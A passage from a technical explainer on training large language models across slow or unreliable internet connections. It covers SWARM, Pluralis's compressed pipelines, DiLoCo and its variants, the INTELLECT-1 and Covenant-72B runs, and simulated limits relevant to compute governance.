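3. If a computer doesn't respond, the trainer stops using it for a few minutes and sends the batch to another copy of the same stage.
4. Every five minutes, the computers compare how much work is waiting at each stage. One from the least busy stage moves to the busiest and downloads that stage's parameters.

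Once the computers in a stage have processed enough data, they average their gradients and update their parameters. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working computer.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the rebalancing in a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures. Without it, throughput averaged 83% of the best possible and fell to 45% in the last hour, because some stages had lost too many computers. Rebalancing raised the average to 96% and the last-hour figure to 89%.

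### The square-cube law

Rerouting solves the problem of unreliable computers but not slow connections. To deal with slow connections, Ryabinin and colleagues rely on what they call the square-cube law: as a model gets wider, the amount of computation grows faster than the amount of data exchanged between stages.

A layer of width d sends d numbers per token to the next stage. Its matrices contain about 12d² parameters, and the forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token. Doubling the width therefore doubles the data and quadruples the computing. (The name comes from multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations and produces n² numbers.)

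The table applies this to a four-layer stage and a 4,096-token sequence, assuming two bytes per number, a card that sustains 100 TFLOP/s and a 200 Mbit/s connection.

| | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations sent | 34 MB | 67 MB |
| Time to send them | 1.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Forward computation | 6.6 × 10^12 FLOP | 26 × 10^12 FLOP |
| Time to compute | 0.07 s | 0.26 s |
| Sending time relative to computing time | 20 times | 10 times |

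The law helps, but not nearly enough by itself. A model would need a width of about 83,000, nearly seven times that of GPT-3, for computing to take as long as sending. Zhang, Liu and Xu (2026), who are unconnected with SWARM, reached a similar result for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training*. They calculate that at 200 megabits per second, each batch would need 50 milliseconds of computing and 1.2 seconds of sending, leaving the GPUs idle about 96% of the time.

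The law also doesn't apply to the exchange of gradients between replicas, which grows as fast as the computing does (see the worked estimate).

Ryabinin and colleagues measured how much of the time GPUs were busy in servers connected at 500 megabits per second, each with one V100, an older data-centre GPU. With one layer per server, the GPUs were busy 18% of the time for a small model, 32% at a width of 4,096 and 82% at GPT-3's width of 12,288. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of connections between continents, lowered these figures to 3%, 15% and 60%.

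### SWARM on 400 cloud GPUs

The main experiment used 400 cloud machines, each with one T4, a low-power data-centre GPU. The cloud provider could withdraw any machine at any time. Over about four weeks, the researchers trained a language model whose learning curve was similar to that of a conventional run on 128 A100s.

They reduced the traffic by sending activations and gradients as 8-bit numbers and by using an unusual model in which the 16 layers of each of the three stages shared one set of parameters. The model had only 1 billion parameters but needed as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion. Each stage therefore did a lot of computing for every number it sent, and had few gradients to average.

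A separate speed test shows how much depended on this design. The best case in the table ignores the time that communication takes.

| Cards | Layers | Samples per second | Best case | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | Shared | 17.6 | 19.2 | 92% |
| 400 T4s | Ordinary | 8.8 | 19.3 | 46% |
| 56 A100s | Shared | 16.9 | 25.5 | 66% |
| 56 A100s | Ordinary | 8.0 | 25.1 | 32% |

With ordinary layers, the T4s lost more than half their potential speed. The A100s lost even more because faster cards finish sooner and then wait for data. The A100s were in seven machines with eight cards each. Servers of that kind usually have NVLink, so a fast link inside the machine evidently didn't remove the bottleneck.

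Ryabinin and colleagues describe their network as slower than 200 megabits per second. But they found that keeping a T4 in the middle stage fully busy takes about 320 megabits per second of upload and 400 of download, plus roughly 100 more in total for averaging gradients and other tasks. Few home connections upload that fast.

### Sending 40 numbers instead of 4,096

Pluralis, a research company that wants many participants to train and own models jointly, built on SWARM and reduced the traffic much further. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models.

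A Transformer layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. After ten layers, a token's activations are its starting values plus the ten layers' additions. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict these additions to a small set of directions that all layers share, known as a subspace. The receiving computer already has the starting values and the directions, so the sender only has to transmit how far the activations have moved along each direction.

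Suppose the width is 3 and layers may only add multiples of (1, 2, 2). A token starts at (5, 0, 1) and is now at (8, 6, 7), so it has moved by 3 × (1, 2, 2). The sender transmits only the number 3, and the receiver reconstructs all three values exactly. The real models have a width of 4,096 and use 40 directions, which reduces the traffic by a factor of about 100. The gradients of the activations travel back in the same compressed form.

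Confining each token's starting values to the subspace as well made the models worse. The starting values therefore have a fixed part, which every computer stores in a table, and a trainable part that stays within the subspace.

Ordinary compression discards information, and Ramasinghe and colleagues prove that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In their tests, a model failed to learn properly when they kept only the largest activations or used a low-rank approximation at 100-fold compression. It also failed with coarser rounding, which can shrink 16-bit numbers at most 16 times. Their own method has no such errors, but it limits what the layers can learn. They argue that this limit does little harm because the affected matrices drift towards a few dominant directions during normal training anyway.

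The results support this for small models. With compression, a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.53 on web text, compared with 12.61 without it. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.) Over slow links, the model trained at 22,000 tokens per second with compression and 871 without.

#### The 8-billion-parameter test

Ramasinghe and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 L4 cards, another low-power data-centre GPU. The cards were in eight cloud machines spread over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 megabits per second between them. The pipeline had 32 stages of one layer each, and consecutive stages were always in different regions.

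With compression, training was as fast as on the same number of cards in a single region linked at 16 gigabits per second or more, and the training curves matched. Without compression, it was 13 times slower. The test used slow connections but reliable cloud machines, so it did not show how the method would work on volunteers' computers.

### Three volunteer runs

Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. Agora is the company's training system, and Node0 was its predecessor.

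| Run | Date | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | 5 |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 500 billion | 58 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | 5 |

Pluralis's list gives 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B, while the technical report gives the 500 billion used here. Node0-7.5B accepted consumer cards with as little as 16 GB of memory, according to a copy of its software page, *node0*. Pluralis describes the 13-billion-parameter run as a systems test. The list gives no loss, speed or baseline for either run, and both stopped far short of the efficient ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so Pluralis-8B is the most informative of the three.

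Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* counts Pluralis among the companies that have successfully trained models this way. The detailed measurements come only from the developers.

#### Who took part in Pluralis-8B

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor nodes took part over 40 days, with about 60 connected at any one time. Each node provided one card with at least 24 GB of memory and needed 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

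Fifty-five percent of the nodes had an RTX 4090 or 5090, 22% had an L40S (a data-centre card), and the rest had professional workstation cards. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second. The median node had 504 GB of main memory, far more than a home PC, which suggests that many contributors used servers. Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces.

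Pluralis also supplied a large part of the computing. The model had 32 layers in seven stages, and contributors could join only the five middle ones. Pluralis ran the first stage on 8 nodes and the last on 16, so its own nodes did all the work for 12 of the 32 layers. It also kept four nodes in each middle stage. Contributors sent in their parameters, but only Pluralis nodes averaged them, because a contributor who left partway through the averaging would have spoiled the result for everyone.

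#### Loss and speed

The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared this run with one on a conventional cluster. The conventional run had a slightly lower loss but stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression and the same infrequent parameter averaging, so the gap in loss measures the effect of unreliable and uneven computers, not compression.

The closest evidence on the effect of compression is a test in which a 1-billion-parameter model's loss matched that of a conventional run for about 10,000 steps. It is unclear how much better an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model would be after 500 billion tokens.

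The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. That is 63% of the throughput, relative to the cards' peak speed, that Avraham and colleagues give for H100s training a similar model. The cards' combined peak speed equals that of about 40 H100s, so the network trained about as fast as 25 H100s in a data centre, or just over three eight-card servers.

### Delays, uplinks and departures

Delay limited the contributors more than bandwidth did. Bandwidth beyond the required minimum made no difference, but nodes with the shortest delays averaged 98 batches per minute, while those with the longest averaged 58. Part of this gap arose because the nodes with short delays also had more L40S cards, which processed the most batches of any card type.

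Each batch went back to its trainer after every stage, which added another trip across the internet. Avraham and colleagues kept the GPUs supplied with work by running 745 trainers, each with one sequence in progress. At 170,000 tokens per second, a sequence must have spent about 18 seconds in the system, including waiting time. A long pipeline can be slow for each sequence and still have high throughput if enough sequences are in progress.

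Cards in the middle stages were still busy only 42 to 50% of the time, compared with 81 to 87% in the first and last stages. Slow connections don't account for all of the idle time, because Pluralis kept spare capacity in the middle stages so that machines leaving wouldn't slow the run, and the last stage limited the speed of the others.

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models will suffer less from delay, because the computing per stage grows while the delay stays the same. This follows from the square-cube law if the number of stages stays fixed. But they acknowledge that a larger model on cards of the same size needs more stages, and therefore more trips. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, computers in its newer design, which it tested in the 13-billion-parameter run, send activations directly to the next stage instead of through the trainers.

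**Slow uplinks** exclude many homes. Compression shrinks a 4,096-token sequence in Pluralis-8B from 84 MB to 0.8 MB, which cuts the time to send it over a 200-megabit-per-second connection from 3.4 seconds to 0.03. But a card in a middle stage handles several sequences per second and also has to exchange parameters. Avraham and colleagues estimate that this takes 113 to 186 megabits per second in each direction. When they simulated connections of 50 and 100 megabits per second, the parameter exchange failed more often.

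Zhang and colleagues cite average fixed broadband speeds for 2023 of 88 megabits per second in Central and Eastern Europe and 157 in the Asia-Pacific region. Both are below the minimum speed for Pluralis-8B, and home connections often upload more slowly than they download. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model over simulated 80-megabit-per-second links at nearly full speed, but they used reliable computers and a single replica.

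Nodes joined and left throughout the run, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. New nodes needed 500 steps, or about seven hours, to catch up before their work counted.

In tests with the 1-billion-parameter model, learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected computers completed the averaging. In response, Avraham and colleagues programmed each computer to leave the run if it failed in two out of three rounds.

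When a computer joins, Pluralis checks that it is running unmodified software, but Pluralis' *Overview* lists defences against sabotage by participants as future work.

Too many replicas can also be a problem. Avraham and colleagues could have sped up the run by adding nodes to the last stage, but decided against it because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart between averaging steps. This weakens one of the developers' replies to sceptics. Sceptics object that volunteers could never gather enough hardware, and Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, responds by pointing to Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. That figure shows how much hardware people will connect if someone pays them, but not how many computers can usefully train one model.

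Long also replies to the objection that training this way will always cost more. He argues that it saves on cooling and can use cheap surplus electricity, and that price matters less than the quality of the model the combined hardware can produce. So far, the combined hardware has been small. Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's main training stage.

### What a fast link inside the machine would have added

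In SWARM's main experiment and in Pluralis-8B, each node had a single card, so NVLink or P2P would have added nothing. The 8-billion-parameter test used machines with eight cards each, but consecutive stages were in different regions, so pipeline traffic always crossed the internet. A faster link could only have sped up the exchange between the two cards that served each stage, and only if they were in the same machine.

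A volunteer with two cards in one computer could spend less time waiting for data by placing consecutive stages on them, which would keep one of the transfers inside the machine. In the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, a card typically computed for 276 milliseconds per batch and waited 139 milliseconds for data. The link between the two cards wouldn't need to be fast. Even without compression, the 84 MB of activations for one sequence would take about 5 milliseconds under the cap, 1.5 with P2P and 0.2 over an H100's NVLink. Replacing the capped path with NVLink would save about 5 milliseconds, which is less than 2% of the computing time.

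The cap would matter more if single layers became too large for one card, because volunteers would then need tensor parallelism. Long points out that a layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB in 16-bit form. At 16 bytes per parameter, the layer's full training state would be about 14 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

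## Synchronising rarely: DiLoCo and the 72-billion-parameter Covenant run

A pipeline across many homes sends activations for every batch, so Pluralis had to compress them heavily. The alternative is to give each participant a full copy of the model and let the copies train separately for minutes or hours between exchanges. The connections between participants can then be very slow, but each participant needs enough hardware to train the whole model.

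### The DiLoCo algorithm

The standard method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *DiLoCo*. It uses two optimizers, an inner one that trains each replica and an outer one that merges the results. One round has five steps:

1. All R replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Replica i ends with parameters θᵢ.
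3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas average these differences over the network: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) / R.
5. The outer optimizer treats Δ like a gradient. It first updates a running total of past differences, called the momentum: m ← βm + Δ. The new shared parameters are then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

Here α sets the size of the outer step, and β sets how slowly old differences fade. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With α = 0.4, β = 0.9 and a momentum of 0.05 from earlier rounds, the new momentum is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.125. The parameter moves to 1.00 − 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.923.

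DiLoCo greatly reduces traffic. When nodes with 500-megabit connections train a 10-billion-parameter model using ordinary data parallelism with 32-bit gradients, each node sends nearly 80 GB per step. This takes 21 minutes, so 100 steps need about 36 hours of communication. DiLoCo with H = 100 needs only one 21-minute exchange for the same 100 steps. Sending 8-bit numbers shortens that exchange to just over five minutes.

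Douillard and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 400 million parameters. With eight replicas and H = 500, a partly trained 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same data and computation. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) reproduced the method in *OpenDiLoCo* and trained a model across two continents, with the GPUs computing 90 to 95% of the time.

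### Streaming and decoupled versions

In the original method, the GPUs sit idle while the differences for the whole model cross the network. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*:

- The replicas exchange a few layers at a time. With H = 100 and two groups of layers, one group synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350, which halves the peak traffic.
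- Training continues during the exchange. When the merged layers arrive a few steps later, each replica blends them with its own current version.
- The replicas send 4-bit numbers but add them up in 32-bit form.

In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the GPUs computing 95% of the time, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism. The simulation leaves out the links between devices at the same site, so it doesn't measure the effect of capping GPU links inside a machine.

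All replicas still have to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that requirement. Each replica sends its layers to a central synchroniser, which merges them once a minimum number of replicas have reported, waiting briefly for slower ones if there is time. Replicas that have processed more tokens get more weight. A replica that fails misses the merge and picks up the current shared parameters when it returns.

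Google DeepMind (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average. A single synchronised group did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 decoupled groups. It also reports a real training run that finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. This tolerance for failures would help owners of cheap, mismatched machines, but decoupling doesn't reduce the memory each replica needs.

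### What extra replicas cost in quality

Rare synchronisation changes what the model learns, and the effect grows with the number of replicas. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, using H = 30 and 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

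| Model size | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

A single replica does slightly better than ordinary training because the outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to merge. The penalty for using several replicas shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four replicas, the penalty is about the same at 10 billion, although Charles and colleagues predicted that model's settings from smaller models rather than tuning them.

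These small percentages correspond to much larger differences in computation, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Under Charles and colleagues' fitted law for ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. Computation grows with N², because larger models are also trained on more tokens. Offsetting a 1% increase in loss therefore takes about 23% more computation.

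Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one replica to eight is like dividing training compute by 1.5. The losses for the 550-million-parameter model imply the same factor, and those for the 2.4-billion-parameter model imply about 1.35.

DiLoCo partly offsets this cost by training well with larger batches. Charles and colleagues estimate from their fit that the best total batch size roughly doubles as the number of replicas rises from one to eight, so more cards can usefully share each step.

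Two studies from 2026 examine why extra replicas hurt training. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) explain that each replica gets a smaller share of a fixed batch, so its gradients are noisier. Adam rescales those gradients before they are averaged across replicas, which gives a different result from averaging first. In the extreme case of an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, two replicas with gradients of +3 and −1 produce updates that cancel out, even though the average gradient is +1. The noise can also be concentrated in a few directions, where the merged update is least accurate.

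Belilovsky and colleagues found that inner optimizers that spread the noise more evenly handle 8 to 96 replicas better. At 96 replicas, their loss relative to ordinary data parallelism worsened by up to 6% less than with existing methods. Letting Adam average over more steps also helps when each replica's batch is small.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) change the merging step instead. Their method, IsoLoCo, breaks the averaged update of each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. In tests with up to 128 replicas, it beat DiLoCo by a margin that grew with the number of replicas, and it substantially narrowed the gap to ordinary training. The factor of 1.5 is therefore not fixed, though the models tested had at most about a billion parameters.

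### INTELLECT-1

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Thirty providers contributed machines on three continents, with up to 14 nodes active at once. The best connections between nodes ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second.

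Each node trained alone for 100 inner steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged 8-bit updates. The exchange took about two minutes within the United States and seven to eight minutes worldwide.

| Location of nodes | Median exchange | Time spent computing | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, no exchange | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 1.7 min | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 min | 85.6% | 37.1% |
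| Three continents | 7.8 min | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The run survived most node departures, but when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's first Llama models, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored lower than both. The training data differed, so these scores don't show how much of the gap came from DiLoCo. Epoch AI places the model roughly level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation and came out around the same time.

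### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), mostly from the company Covenant AI, report a much larger run in *Covenant-72B*. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for every token, the run took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. That is about a seventh of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's main training stage, calculated the same way but counting only the parameters that each token uses.

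Anyone could join without approval. A blockchain network, Bittensor, coordinated the participants and rewarded them for useful work. A validator tested submitted updates on small samples of data to see whether they lowered the model's loss. It also checked that each update helped more on the data assigned to the participant who submitted it than on other data, to catch participants who copied others' work. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 updates per round and a maximum of 20.

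#### How SparseLoCo compresses updates

Synchronising every 30 steps would not have been enough by itself, because a full set of 32-bit differences for this model is 288 GB. The run used SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. It replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum with a buffer, e, on each replica:

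1. After its inner steps, the replica adds its difference to the buffer: e ← βe + Δᵢ.
2. It divides the buffer into blocks of 4,096 numbers, picks the 64 largest in each block by absolute value, and rounds them to 2 bits. These numbers are its message.
3. It subtracts the message from the buffer and keeps the rest for later rounds.
4. All replicas average the messages and update the parameters: θ ← θ − α × average.

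If a parameter changes only slightly but always in the same direction, its entry in the buffer grows until it is among the 64 largest. Little information is permanently lost, and the buffer acts much like momentum.

Each number in the message needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the original 4,096 × 32 = 131,072. This reduces the 288 GB to about 2 GB.

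Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 15. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when it sent 3% of the values in each update and 2.79 when it sent 0.8%. Covenant-72B sent 1.6% and synchronised half as often, so its loss penalty is uncertain.

#### Time spent communicating

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report this figure for 20 participants, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110.

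The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with those limits. Every participant uploads 2 GB and downloads the updates of 19 others, which would take about 12 minutes at those speeds. The GPUs would then compute only a little over 60% of the time. Perhaps the limits applied to each of a machine's eight GPUs, which would bring the time close to 70 seconds. Even if the GPUs computed only 60% of the time, the method would work over connections thousands of times slower than NVLink.

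Each new participant also adds 2 GB to what every other participant downloads, whereas in an ordinary all-reduce, traffic per participant levels off as more join.

#### Benchmark results

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with INTELLECT-1 and with two models that other developers had trained in ordinary data centres, K2 and Llama 2 70B. They ran all the tests themselves, without giving the models worked examples, so the INTELLECT-1 scores differ from Prime Intellect's own.

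| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |

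Covenant-72B is roughly level with K2 and a little behind Llama 2 70B, which used nearly twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B had newer training data, including some instruction data near the end of training. Better data could hide any harm from synchronising rarely. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and they did not train the same model in a single data centre.

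### The hardware behind each replica

Every full node in INTELLECT-1 had eight H100s. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, and some contributed more. These are data-centre GPUs with NVLink, so a cap on consumer cards would not have affected either run.

Both runs also used full sharding, which puts a heavy load on the links inside each node. Jaghouar and colleagues write that sharding lets the nodes take advantage of NVLink, while DiLoCo handles the slow connections between nodes. The original DiLoCo paper assumes that each replica trains on devices in one place. The two runs therefore show that training can work with a slow network between replicas, but they don't show whether it would also work with slow links inside each replica.

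A rough calculation suggests how much Covenant-72B relied on NVLink. If a node processed its share of the batch in two micro-batches, each GPU would have to fetch the other seven eighths of the 16-bit parameters twice per micro-batch and exchange the same amount of gradient data once, or about 760 GB per step. This takes under a second over a B200's NVLink, but 51 seconds at the 14.75 GB/s that Luo and colleagues measured for eight capped RTX 5090s. Each inner step took 40 seconds, so the cap would lengthen it by more than a quarter even if communication overlapped perfectly with computation, and more than double it with no overlap.

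Memory matters as well. Eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of memory in total, enough for the whole training state of a 72-billion-parameter model, while eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB.

INTELLECT-1 would be easier to move to consumer cards. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes 160 GB, which fits in a node with eight 32 GB cards. The node could use a pipeline instead of full sharding, so the cap would slow it only slightly. At 100 TFLOP/s per card, it would be about a quarter as fast as a node with eight H100s, and 100 inner steps would take nearly three hours. An eight-minute exchange would take 5% of the time. But matching the speed of 14 H100 nodes would take about 60 consumer nodes, and the quality penalty would be larger if each had its own replica.

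### Fitting a 72-billion-parameter replica on 32 GB cards

The number of cards needed depends on what has to stay in GPU memory. In their streaming paper, Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for 32-bit parameters and Adam's data, and another 8 bytes for the outer optimizer's data. That outer data can stay in main memory between exchanges, as it did in INTELLECT-1.

| Data kept on the cards | Bytes per parameter | Total | 32 GB cards |
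|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit parameters and Adam's data | 12 | 864 GB | 27 |
| Usual 16-bit training state, with gradients | 16 | 1,152 GB | 36 |
| 32-bit parameters, Adam's data and outer data | 20 | 1,440 GB | 45 |

These counts leave no room for activations, and the model doesn't divide evenly. Each of Covenant-72B's 80 layers needs about 14 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so a card can hold two. The table that converts 262,208 possible tokens into numbers needs 34 GB, more than one card has. A workable layout would use six nodes with eight cards each. Forty cards would hold two layers each, and the other eight would share the token table.

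This replica would have to be a pipeline, because full sharding over 10-gigabit Ethernet would need nearly five minutes of traffic between the six nodes for each micro-batch, while the computing for the entire step would take about 35 seconds.

The pipeline is much less demanding. The 40 cards that hold layers together do 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about as much as one of Covenant's eight-B200 machines achieved. Memory is so tight that the cards would have to recompute most activations, which adds a third to the computation. With 192 sequences per step, they would also be idle about 17% of the time. An inner step would take roughly 68 seconds instead of 40.

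While the pipeline is full, each node in the middle sends and receives about 0.23 GB/s each way. A 10-gigabit network can carry five times that, and the capped path inside the node can carry about 70 times that. A 1-gigabit network would cut training speed nearly in half, and home connections would need the activation compression that Pluralis uses.

On paper, 20 such replicas could repeat the Covenant run with 960 capped cards, taking about 1.7 times as long. The six nodes in each replica would need a local 10-gigabit network, but the replicas could be far apart. No one has reported a run like this.

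### DiLoCoX: pipelines combined with rare synchronisation

In the closest test, *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 A800s with 40 GB of memory each. One replica's training state takes about 1.7 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, so each replica needs at least 43 of these cards. They split each replica across cards with a pipeline and synchronised the replicas over a network limited to 1 gigabit per second.

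DiLoCoX starts with 125 inner steps per round and adjusts the number during training. It compresses the differences by approximating each matrix with a simpler one and rounding the result to 4 bits. The exchange runs during the next round of training, so each outer step uses differences that are one round old.

The table shows speed and loss after 4,000 steps.

| Method | Tokens per second | Loss |
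|---|---|---|
| Ordinary all-reduce | 10.4 | 3.90 |
| DiLoCoX without adaptive compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 2,197 | 4.15 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |

The full method was 357 times as fast as all-reduce, but all-reduce over a 1-gigabit network is hardly usable for a model this large. The full method's total throughput of 3,728 tokens per second works out to about 15 TFLOP/s per A800, or 5% of the card's peak, so the cards must have spent most of their time on something other than useful arithmetic.

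A loss of 4.20 is nearly 8% higher than 3.90, though Qi and colleagues call the effect on quality negligible. Charles and colleagues found a penalty of about 1% with eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues' test ended very early in training and used WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, so the gap after a full run could be quite different.

DiLoCoX shows that a replica can be much larger than one node's memory, on cards with only slightly more memory than an RTX 5090. It doesn't test the cap on links inside a machine, because the 1-gigabit limit applied only to the exchange between replicas. The pipeline traffic inside each replica could use faster links, and Qi and colleagues do not report how fast those were.

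## Simulated and forecast limits on size

As of May 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest published DiLoCo run, so nobody has measured how the method works at ten or a hundred times that scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates this with a simulator based on published experiments. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

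The simulated developer trains one model at many small sites. Each site has the computing power of 16 H100s, a size taken from a proposed international agreement that would require larger clusters to be registered. In the standard case, the sites have 100-megabit connections with a delay of 100 milliseconds and train for 740 days. The delay hardly matters because sending an update takes far longer.

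### How the simulator counts losses

The simulator first works out how many operations all the chips perform. It then multiplies the total by an efficiency, η, to find how much computation a single cluster would need for the same result. Rahman calls this local-equivalent compute. The efficiency is the product of four factors:

- The first covers the synchronisation interval. Replicas that take H inner steps between exchanges drift apart, which costs a share of α × log₁₀(H). For a 250-billion-parameter model, α is about 0.05, so H = 50 gives a factor of about 0.91.
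- Compressing the updates 150-fold gives a factor of 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
- Replica divergence is the loss from averaging replicas that have learned from different data. Two replicas can each find a good solution while the average of the two is worse than either. This factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90, and it falls as replicas are added and rises with model size.
- Activation compression matters only when a pipeline spreads one replica over several sites. Otherwise the factor is 1.

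For example, η is 0.37 with 34 sites and H = 19. The synchronisation interval and compression together reduce η by only about 7%, so replica divergence must cause nearly all the rest of the loss, multiplying η by about 0.40.

A separate penalty, χ, applies to models that are too small for the amount of training. A replica has to fit in one site's memory unless a pipeline splits it across sites, so a large run may have to train a small model for a long time. In the 34-site case, a model with 160 billion parameters is trained on about 28 trillion tokens, seven times as many per parameter as would be efficient. χ is then 0.625, so a model of a better size could have matched the result of 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute with only 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Rahman considers this penalty too harsh for moderate overtraining, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to run.

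### Where efficiency falls

The table shows the cheapest setups in Rahman's simulations for increasingly large runs. For comparison, the fourth column extends Epoch AI's estimate that eight replicas divide training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI's own extension goes to 10,000 replicas, where the factor is about 6.

| Sites | Chips per site | η in the simulator | η from Epoch AI's estimate | Local-equivalent FLOP | Hardware cost |
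|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 H100s | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 7 | 16 GH200s | 0.60 | 0.68 | 3.4 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 34 | 16 GH200s | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $30.7 million |
| 101 | 16 GH200s | 0.26 | 0.41 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $91.3 million |
| 625 | 50 A100s | 0.15 | 0.28 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $441 million |

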